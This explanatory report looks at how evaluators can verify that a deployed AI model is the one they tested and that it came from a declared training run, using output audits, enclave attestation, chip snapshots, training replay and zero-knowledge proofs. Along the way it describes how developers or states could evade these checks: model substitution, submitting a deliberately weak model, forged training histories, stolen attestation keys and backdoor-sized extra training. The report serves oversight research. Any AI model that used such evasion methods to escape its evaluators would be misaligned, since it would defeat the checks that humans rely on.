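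When the committed model is served honestly, rounding almost never produces a large distance. When a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model was served at its normal 16-bit precision, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 per cent of steps. That share rose to 1.7 per cent when the model was served at 8 bits, and to 11 per cent when an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model gave the answers instead.

An answer fails the audit if too many of its steps have a large distance. Guo and colleagues set the limits so that, by their estimate, an honest answer would fail less than once in 100,000 audits. They extrapolated this rate from tests of only a few thousand requests. With these limits, the audit caught 42 to 99 per cent of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of those from an 8-bit copy.

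Even a test that catches only 1 per cent of bad answers can expose a misbehaving provider if the auditor repeats it often enough. If a provider misbehaves on 10 per cent of requests, each audit has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it, and about 3,000 audits give a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection. If the provider substitutes a smaller model that the test detects 42 per cent of the time, about 70 audits would give the same chance.

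To protect honest providers further, the auditor can ignore up to three failures in 3,000 audits. An honest provider would have a less than one in ten million chance of exceeding that limit. If the auditor ran 3,000 audits every day, the cheating provider would exceed the limit on about 35 per cent of days, and its chance of staying within it for a month would be about two in a million.

The logging slowed the providers' service by at most 1 per cent and needs only about a kilobyte of storage per token. These figures cover the logging but not the proofs. In the experiments, the researchers recomputed the answers in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor, which took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. They generated no zero-knowledge proofs. Sable's figures give a rough idea of what cryptographic proofs might add. For its 32-billion-weight model, 3,000 proofs of 4,096 tokens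 each would cost about $190 and keep one chip busy for about three days.

### When the developer is a state

Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating vendor misbehaves on at least 10 per cent of requests, cannot tell the auditor from an ordinary customer, and will not use extra computing power to cheat. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that swaps models to save money.

A state may need its undeclared model only a few times, so random checks could easily miss it. Suppose a government system answers ten million requests a day, and ten of those answers come from an undeclared model that plans cyberattacks. Three thousand random checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including even one of the ten. For a 95 per cent chance, the evaluator would need to check about three million answers, even with a test that recognised every answer from the undeclared model.

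Three million proofs may now be feasible. They would cost about $190,000 at Sable's price, or about $19 million if a larger model with secret weights made each proof a hundred times as expensive. That is a lot for one day's answers, but a state that feared such a system might consider paying it occasionally. The log would also be manageable, at about five terabytes a day, assuming 500 tokens per answer and a kilobyte per token.

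Getting a fair sample would be harder, because an inspector who cannot pose as a user of a closed military network would have to draw answers from a log that the state keeps. DiFR would also require the inspector's equipment to process the prompts and answers in readable form. A state is unlikely to allow this for secret work unless both sides trust the equipment to disclose only the result.

Above all, the log has to be complete, because sampling cannot find answers that the state leaves out of it. Baker and colleagues propose detecting omissions at a known data centre by using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work its AI chips have done, then checking that the declared uses add up to that total.

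## Can secure hardware show that the tested model is the one in use?

Cryptographic proofs still take dozens of times as much computing as producing the answers they check. Secure hardware can provide similar evidence at close to normal speed, but the evaluator then has to trust the chip.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off, but should not be able to read its contents or alter them unnoticed. Early enclaves had too little memory for large models, but newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine (an operating system and everything that runs on it).

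### Remote attestation

Companies mostly use enclaves to keep customers' data private from whoever runs the server. For an evaluator, the more useful feature is remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software the enclave has loaded.

The evaluator first sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip hashes the code in the enclave, then signs the hash and the nonce together. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* writes the signed statement as

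σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is a secret key that the chip's designers tried to make impossible to extract. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks the evaluator makes. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, which shows that the enclave is genuine. The hash must match the hash of a program the evaluator approved. The nonce must be the one the evaluator just sent, since otherwise the developer could replay an old statement.

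The enclave often loads the weights after it starts, so this first hash may not cover them. In that case, the approved program hashes the weights, and the chip signs that hash together with the program's own hash. A hacked voting machine may report a false hash, but in an enclave the chip has already hashed the program that reports the weights' hash.

An evaluator can collect one of these statements during the test and another from a deployed server. If both contain the same hash of the weights, and the enclaves are sound, the server has loaded the tested model. This is stronger evidence than matching the files on the server's disk, because the server might not use those files. The statement can also cover the rest of the system. Bicakci's design, for an agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications, puts the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template into one signed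 record, so an auditor could detect if any of them were replaced.

Each attestation describes only one enclave. Users who demand an attestation with every answer can check which model produced those answers, but they learn nothing about the developer's other servers. The hash also describes the program only as it was at launch, so it would not change if an attacker later exploited a bug in the program.

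### Attestable Audits

A developer usually wants to keep its weights secret from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-protocol design in which both sides send their secrets to an enclave that neither can look into.

The first protocol, Prepare, is optional and makes a quantised copy of a model that is too large for the enclave. The enclave starts up, generates a pair of encryption keys, and publishes the public key with an attestation. The developer checks the attestation and uploads the model in a form that only this enclave can decrypt. The enclave quantises the model, hashes both versions, and publishes a signed statement that the quantised copy came from the original. It then encrypts the copy, returns it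 to the developer, and shuts down.

The test takes place in a fresh enclave. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and the code that scores the answers. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps both sides' code from interfering with the rest of the process. It releases a single overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Both go into a public log.

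The third protocol, Inference, covers deployment. A new enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. When the developer uploads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash does not match. A user checks the attestation and encrypts a question with the enclave's key, so the developer cannot read the question or divert it to another model. The user receives an answer and a signed statement that links the model, question, answer and test score. Each user's session starts with blank memory, which prevents one person's questions from leaking into another's answers.

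The signed statement from Prepare shows where the quantised copy came from, but not that the copy behaves like the original. Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless allow a developer to test the copy and deploy the full model based on the result. In their experiments, a 4-bit model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the full-precision version scored 58.9 per cent. Some of the difference came from the amount of text each set-up could process at once. Still, a developer that wanted its model to look weak would benefit from testing the quantised copy. An evaluator enforcing a limit on capability should therefore accept only a model whose hash matches that of the tested model.

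The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, news summaries and toxic language. Nitro enclaves run on ordinary processors, which are far slower at this work than GPUs, the chips that run most large models:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
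|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU, full-precision model | 202 | $0.12 |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives an overhead of 21.7 times, but that appears to compare the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave slowed the processor by only 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to run it. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would take nearly three hours to write 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens. The GPU would take about a minute and a half.

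### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but noted that these enclaves did not yet work across several GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have since removed that limit by extending the enclave to the links between GPUs, so one protected model can run on several of them.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with confidential computing protection on and off, using one server with eight B200 chips. Each chip has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the server could hold a model with more than a trillion weights at 8 bits per weight. With protection on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, generated text about 1.5 per cent more slowly on four chips and about 3 per cent more slowly on eight.

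Software not adapted for enclaves can lose much more speed. In one test on a single chip, protection cut a small model's output from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. The processor sends the GPU its instructions through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. The software sent about 185 instructions at every step of generating text, so this added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Sending the instructions in bundles removes most of this delay. With bundling and further software changes, the loss on one chip fell below 1 per cent in most tests.

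Protecting training added more overhead, at 10 to 13 per cent, because the chips exchange much more data. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They tested only one server, did not measure how long attestation takes, and assumed the enclave was secure.

Results on the previous generation of chips were less encouraging. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, compared protected and unprotected H100 chips. Protection slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 15 per cent, from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239, and a 30-billion-weight model by 17 per cent. (The paper's figures are 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they are calculated relative to the slower speed.) The first token took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, so better software might recover some of the loss. They advise operators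 to set aside 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity.

The largest models need more than eight chips. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one rack, and NVIDIA states that the system's protection covers the whole rack. When NVIDIA launched the system in January 2026, it planned for partners to sell it from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). If a model runs on such a rack, its evaluator needs evidence about every chip and every switch between them. In a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on enclave technology, NVIDIA called it a challenge to attest dozens of devices as one trusted system.

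### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Enclaves are already in large-scale commercial use. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran only on Apple's own chips from 2024 until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device will trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple promises to publish all the programs so that outside researchers can inspect them. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. If a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation must rest on chips from at least two independent vendors. Apple does not rely on enclaves alone to stop someone with privileged access to a server.

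People also check parts of the system. Apple commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over the system that sets up the servers. Apple phased in the full protections on Google's machines over the summer of 2026.

Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can run attestation as part of a mass-market service, but its purpose is to protect users' privacy. Apple keeps full control of the software and can approve a new version at any time. An evaluator would also need a rule that servers may load only weights that have passed the test. Microsoft's Azure service comes closer to this, although Microsoft still decides which versions to approve. Bicakci reports that the service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

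### When the owner of the machine is the suspect

Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop even an attacker with physical access to the machine. Researchers with such access have since broken this protection and extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines.

A machine's owner could use a stolen key to sign a statement that an enclave had loaded the tested model, even though the owner was running a different one. The signature would be genuine, the hash would match and the nonce would be fresh, so all three of the evaluator's checks would succeed.

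When someone finds a flaw in an enclave's software, the manufacturer can issue an update, and attestations then show which machines have not installed it. Physical attacks are harder to deal with. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel and AMD both consider them outside what their enclaves defend against, and no update can fix the weakness in chips already in use.

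A business that rents an enclave from a cloud company may reasonably accept this risk, because the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own servers and would risk its reputation by doing so. In an arms-control inspection, though, the party under suspicion owns the building and can spend months attacking a server in private.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who would spend heavily but want to avoid discovery from those who don't mind being discovered. A state that wants to stay in a treaty fears discovery, so inspectors don't have to make tampering impossible as long as they are likely to notice it afterwards.

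### Seals and inspections

Servers can be kept in tamper-evident enclosures, which show damage if anyone opens them. A tamper-respondent enclosure also destroys the secrets stored inside when it detects an intrusion. O'Gara and colleagues describe designs that use a mesh of fine wires, or radio waves whose reflections change when someone breaches the case. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect an intrusion.

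Most research on protecting hardware from its users concerns devices such as smart cards. AI servers are much harder to enclose. Smart cards need very little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and the heat has to escape. Technicians also have to open the case when a chip fails. False alarms would interrupt the work too. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every 30 years, the data centre would have nearly one a day.

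Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures around monitoring devices. The same approach could apply to servers. Suppose a state has opened 50 of 1,000 sealed servers. Inspectors who examine 60 of the 1,000 at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one opened server. If the state has opened only one, their chance is 6 per cent. One may be enough for the state to cheat, because it could use a key stolen from that server to sign statements about work done on other machines.

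Evaluators can limit the damage by tying each key to a specific machine and location. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) mentions that an outside party could certify the location and its hardware, with sensors to detect intruders. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and compare their identifiers with a register. Both sides would also monitor the entrances so that nobody could remove a chip, alter it and bring it back.

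*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes the strictest version. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, with tamper-proof cameras and independent measurements of power use and network traffic. If doubt remained, the operator would have to switch the hardware off, and the inspectors would check that it stayed off.

All these measures have to start early. If a state has had a server to itself for a month before inspectors seal it, the state may already have copied its key, and sealing the server won't undo that. The surest remedy is to track each chip from the factory to the data centre, which requires help from the chipmakers.

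### Chips from several vendors

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the whole audit separately on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. An evaluator who doubts one manufacturer can then rely on evidence from another.

Running the test on two makes of enclave makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each make has a 10 per cent chance of being insecure, independently of the other. If the evaluator accepts only results that both enclaves confirm, a false result could pass only if both were insecure, which has a 1 per cent chance. But both enclaves hold the secret weights and test questions, so either could leak them, and the chance that at least one is insecure is 19 per cent. A state that would rather risk a false result than lose its weights might refuse to use two enclaves.

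The two risks may not be independent either. A second vendor protects better against a dishonest manufacturer than against a dishonest owner. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so an owner who can defeat one company's enclave may well be able to defeat the other's.

### Who makes the chips

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that certifies the chip's key. If the manufacturer certified a key that was not locked inside a genuine chip, whoever held that key could produce false attestations that evaluators would accept. In the Attestable Audits prototype, everyone had to trust Amazon, which both supplies the enclaves and runs the data centres.

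Very few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced logic chips and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. NVIDIA, an American company, leads in chip design. With so few suppliers, inspectors could plausibly track every new chip. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that most of these companies are in countries allied with the United States, which gives China a reason for distrust.

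Suppose the United States and China both run their declared models on NVIDIA chips. An American inspector in China can have some confidence in NVIDIA's signature, as long as nobody has tampered with the servers. A Chinese inspector in America has to consider that the US government might have obtained a false certificate from NVIDIA. China might also worry that the chips in its own data centres contain a hidden circuit that leaks its model's weights. If China instead used chips it designed and made itself, American inspectors would have the same doubts about its attestations.

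Both sides may worry about such a plot even without evidence of one, because neither can easily rule it out. O'Gara and colleagues note that more complex chips make it harder for an attacker to find the right circuit to alter, but also harder for an inspector to find an alteration. They suggest leaving the security functions to a small separate component, which would be easier to examine than a whole AI chip. They also suggest using mathematical proofs to show that the most important software behaves correctly, even under attack.

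Baker and colleagues would rely less on the inspected state's own chips. Devices outside the AI chips would record a sample of the data passing between servers. The inspecting state could get these devices from a supply chain it trusts, and both states would examine them before use. A "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both states help to secure, would analyse the sample. The inspected state would have to accept some risk, such as the other side bribing a guard, but Baker and colleagues observe that it already runs that risk in its own data centres.

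A trusted cluster could hold the reference copy of the committed model and use it to check sampled answers, as DiFR does. The cluster would check only a small share of the answers, so it could be slow and use a few chips that both states had examined closely. But DiFR works best when the evaluator's chips are the same type as the ones that produced the answers, and one of the two states distrusts those chips.

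## Can the tested weights be traced to a declared training run?

The checks described so far mostly concern the deployment link. They can show that the model in use is the one the evaluator tested, but a developer could pass all of them with a weak model trained specially for the test. To establish the training link, the evaluator needs evidence that the tested weights came from the declared run and that the run used the declared data and amount of computing.

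A reliable record of the run would also help the evaluator decide what to test for. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) lists questions such a record could answer, including whether the data contained code for breaking into computers, whether the developer secretly started from another model's weights, and whether the developer carried out the safety training it promised.

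### Repeating parts of the training

Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the software gives the model a batch of data and measures how badly the model predicts it, a number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments. If a weight is 2.00, its gradient is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result.

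*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) builds a checking scheme on this fact. The developer puts the settings, the checkpoints and hashes of the training data into a hash tree and signs its root. An evaluator can then repeat the whole run or, with much less computation, a random sample of the stretches between checkpoints. As with deployed answers, a random sample can easily miss rare cheating. A single false stretch can also hide a lot of undeclared training, because it may contain many more steps than the developer declared.

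Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a similar record to settle who owns a model. The owner logs checkpoints, settings and the order of the data, and a judge reruns selected stretches of training. Rounding differences between machines prevent an exact match, so the judge accepts any result within a tolerance. A thief with only the final weights would have to forge the log, and the researchers argued that doing so by working backwards from those weights would take at least as much computing as training the model. But Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forged logs could pass the original checks, and concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how training works.

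Even a robust version would protect only against someone who wanted to avoid the cost of training. A state hiding a model from inspectors has already paid that cost and has the true record, and it might be willing to spend as much again to produce a false one.

### Snapshots from the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system designed for this stronger opponent. Built-in software on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later retrieve snapshots from a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer would have to produce a training transcript (the ordered data, settings and checkpoints) that leads to it. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

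A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only part of it. But even a part has so many possible values that two different runs would practically never produce matching snapshots. Snapshots also give the evaluator a starting point that the developer did not choose, so a developer that submitted a weak model for testing would still have to explain any snapshots of its strong one.

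Shavit adds two rules that make false transcripts harder to construct. Every run must start from random weights generated from a short seed, to keep a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. The developer must also commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. To protect its secrets, the developer would at first hand over only hashes of the transcript. It would later load the real files into a trusted cluster, which would repeat parts of the training and report only whether the checks succeeded.

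This monitoring covers only chips that run the logging software. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the plan needs. Scher and Thiergart rate on-chip logging as moderately feasible and estimate it would take one to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes methods for checking the transcripts as needing further research and development.

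### Checking a training transcript

Choi and colleagues developed a set of tests for such transcripts, which they call proof-of-training-data. The tests must expose checkpoints that the developer made up and prevent the developer from finding a second training history, with different data, that would actually produce the same weights.

The most direct test is to retrain one segment, the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. The evaluator starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data and gets a result Ŵᵢ, which should be close to the declared checkpoint Wᵢ. Weights move much further in some segments than in others, so the evaluator divides the gap by the average distance moved:

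error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

If both versions moved 10 units from the earlier checkpoint and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.2/10, or 0.02. The evaluator sets a limit somewhat above the error that hardware differences alone cause.

Retraining a segment costs as much as training it did, so the evaluator can afford to retrain only a few. A cheaper test, which the evaluator can run on every segment, relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. Their loss is slightly lower on recent training texts than on similar texts that the developer held back. For a text d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

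M(d, W) = average loss on held-back texts − loss on d

If the average loss on held-back texts is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.12, then M is 0.08. In honest runs, average memorisation of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then faded. Invented checkpoints do not show this peak. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested (1 billion weights), but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

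The evaluator can also use memorisation to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The evaluator measures how much the memorisation of each text changed during the segment and finds the level below which 10 per cent of held-back texts fall. Texts the model trained on should rarely fall below that level, but about 10 per cent of skipped texts should, because they behave like held-back ones. If only 1 per cent of the segment's declared texts fall below the level, the developer can have skipped at most about a tenth of those texts (0.01/0.10).

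### Preventing a second history

Suppose a developer has trained on forbidden data and wants an innocent history that ends in the same weights. If it could choose the starting weights freely, it could claim to have started very close to the final ones. If it could choose the order of the data as well, it might find a sequence that steered the weights where it wanted. Choi and colleagues take away both choices by computing the random seed from the data:

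s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function and d₁ to dₐ are the items of data. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data.

Changing one character of one data item changes the seed, which gives completely different starting weights and a completely different data order. If the developer removed the forbidden data from the record after training, the record would imply starting weights and an order that did not fit the real checkpoints. The developer could only look for a better fit by trying one dataset or value of r after another.

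To check the order, the evaluator takes a sample of texts that the transcript assigns to a segment and counts how many rose in memorisation by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the order is false, about half should exceed that median. If 70 out of 100 do, the declared order is very probably the real one, because a false order would produce a count that high only about once in 25,000 tries.

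The researchers have not proved that a second history is infeasible to find. They argue informally that a large network can end up with an enormous number of different sets of weights, so a random start is very unlikely to lead to one particular set. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behavior, and a layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million such arrangements. The argument fails for the simplest linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any start.

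### Which forged histories the tests caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, then simulated four kinds of forgery:

| Forged history | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Glued: the record switches from one training run to another | A sudden jump in the weights, after which the model showed no memory of earlier data |
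| Interpolated: invented checkpoints fill the gap between two real ones | No memorisation peaks at the invented checkpoints |
| Added data: one segment included 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent of code from GitHub | An unusually large change in the weights, which retraining confirmed as false |
| Omitted data: the developer skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | A higher estimate of the skipped share than in honest segments |

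The memorisation test could not detect added data, because the evaluator doesn't know which extra texts to try. It worked well against the interpolated and omitted-data forgeries with only 1 per cent of the declared data. At that rate, the new tests require 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training run. The evaluator computes the loss on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text (4 × 1% ÷ 3). This run had 18 segments, so each one the evaluator retrained would add nearly 6 per cent.

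These results come from a very small model, and the researchers made the forgeries themselves. They warn that a developer might combine several kinds of forgery to defeat tests that would catch each one alone. They also report that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or a small direct edit to the weights. Either could be enough to insert a backdoor.

An evaluator could therefore catch a developer that submitted a model from an entirely different run, but might not catch one that had used a little extra training to suppress a particular skill. Retraining could reveal the extra data if the evaluator picked the right segment. Always retraining the last segment would be sensible, since developers usually adjust a model's behaviour late in training.

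### Exact replay

An evaluator who allows a tolerance for rounding can miss a forgery small enough to fall within it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, removed the need for a tolerance by training a model of 1.61 billion weights with software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The software always adds numbers in the same order and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position. It also keeps the training data in the same order however many machines share the work.

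A team at Gensyn published Open-1B's training data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Repeating the whole run on one computer would take too long, so the team invites many people to check individual steps. If the developer had secretly added even one document to a step, anyone who replayed that step would get different weights. But the developer has to use the special software from the start, and it is somewhat slower. Open-1B is also tiny, and everything about it is public. A state that wanted to keep its data secret would have to allow the replay on a trusted cluster.

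Exact replay also works for fine-tuning larger models. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) consider a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check the work. The company commits to its records before the auditor draws a random sample of steps to repeat. Besides the weights, the records must include the running averages of earlier gradients and the state of the random-number generator, because a replay without them would give a different result. The researchers reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In a complete trial on a 7-billion-weight model, a random audit exposed a false report of how far a step had moved the weights.

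An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has only a 23 per cent chance of picking at least one of five false ones. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking more of the steps whose reported figures looked unusual. This group contained 9 of 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which they had skipped the update. For two kinds of altered learning rate, this method took 49 and 67 per cent less time than random checks to reach the same chance of picking a false step. When the unusual-looking group contained none of the skipped updates, it took 38 per cent longer. The company also writes the reports, so it could make false steps look ordinary.

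### When the model writes its own training data

Choi and colleagues state that their method does not apply to reinforcement learning. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in this kind of training, the model writes answers, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to give answers like the successful ones. For example, the model might write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program might reward the two that were correct. Because the model writes the training data during training, the developer cannot hash the data beforehand to set the seed.

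This is a serious gap, because language models often go through reinforcement learning late in their training, as *DéjàQ* (2026) notes. It was the final stage for the model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), whose developers ran it twice from different starting points and got two deployable models. Leading developers such as OpenAI also use it. An evaluator who could trace a model only up to the start of this stage would not have traced the finished model that people use.

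Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in rounds: the developer computes a new seed for each one. A round must contain enough data that the developer can't try every order. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model often generates new answers after only a few updates, so each round has little data to shuffle.

Baker and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning is incompatible with a random data order. They suggest that an evaluator might instead check that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help it forge a training history. One possibility would be to check the answers the model writes during training in the same way as deployed ones. If the developer had used random seeds from an outside source, the evaluator could use a test like DiFR to check whether the model at that point in training would have written those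 answers. The evaluator would also have to check the rewards. DiFR was designed for deployed models, so someone would first have to test whether it works during training, when the weights keep changing.

Secure hardware might provide less detailed evidence. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the hardware's records could in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but how to verify such claims without exposing secrets is an open question. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests that states could also verify how much reinforcement learning a developer had done. Even with both facts, an evaluator would not know what the model had learned from it. Recent advances in exact replay do not solve this problem either, because Donaghy and colleagues and Xia and colleagues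 demonstrated their methods on data that existed before training began.

### Dishonest training code

An evaluator who repeats the training normally runs the developer's own code, which Baker and colleagues warn may be designed to deceive. For example, a supposed training program could just copy finished weights hidden in the data. An evaluator who reran that program would get the declared result every time.

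They suggest requiring the code to have the standard structure of a training program. One function computes the loss, another computes the gradient, and a third updates the weights according to

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where g₁ to gᵢ are the gradients so far and u is a simple rule. The evaluator could limit u to 10,000 characters of code, which leaves far too little room for a hidden copy of the weights. It could also run each function in isolation, so that none can read files it does not need, and replace the developer's gradient function with one it trusts. The loss function would still need close inspection, perhaps by another AI model.

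This is easier than searching a program for every possible backdoor, because the evaluator only has to find code that misbehaves on the declared data and can look for the misbehaviour while the program runs. The data also needs checking, and evaluators could compare its word frequencies with those of ordinary text or trace a sample of it to public datasets. Older datasets would be better for this, because a developer could have planted hidden material in a recent one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are rules of thumb and that someone may find a way around them.

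### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All the methods above require a person or a trusted cluster to handle the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer show that it followed the declared procedure while keeping both secret.

Such proofs now exist for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) presents a system that proves every part of a LoRA training step and demonstrates it on models with up to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) presents a system that combines the proofs of individual steps into one. The combined proof shows that the developer started from a particular public model, followed the declared procedure and used data it had committed to. It can also show that the developer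 kept to agreed quotas for different data sources.

Proving a step took 17 to 31 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens, so 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. An evaluator can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. To make the proofs practical, the researchers replaced some of the usual arithmetic with approximations, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

These proofs suit a company that adapts a public model, but they cover only the training that starts from that model. A state that trains its own model from scratch would need proofs for the whole run. *zkLLMPoT* calls this impractical with current techniques and cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months, and each training step of a large language model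 involves far more computation.

zkLLMPoT therefore proves something easier, which is how well the committed model predicts texts that the auditor chooses after the commitment. The cost doesn't depend on how long the training took, because the proof ignores the training. It could show that a model has some ability, or that it does better than an earlier version, but the weights could have come from any run.

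### A true history of the wrong model

Like a published hash, even a perfect transcript cannot rule out that a state has trained a second, stronger model elsewhere. If the state submitted the weaker model, it would pass every test in this section because its transcript would be accurate. An earlier checkpoint would also pass, since its transcript would be accurate up to that point, even though the developer kept training. Detecting either substitution requires evidence of what the state's other chips were doing and for how long.

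The developer can also train many models honestly and submit whichever one suits it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, November 2026) studies this kind of selection. It distinguishes selection from editing a model's weights by hand, which an auditor with the training code and data can discover because the code produces the unedited model. The same audit would not detect selection, because running the code on the data produces exactly the model that the developer submitted.

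The researchers used four datasets about people, such as loan applicants and criminal defendants, to test how much a developer could gain by choosing among models. For each dataset they trained more than 2,000 models with different methods, settings and random seeds. They kept only those whose accuracy score was no more than 1 per cent worse than that of a model chosen in good faith. For 38 per cent of the defendants in one dataset, at least one of these models reversed the original decision. The figure was 48.5 per cent for a small set of German loan applicants, but below 5 per cent for a large set of US census records. Requiring the models to do well on several measures reduced these figures but did not eliminate the problem.

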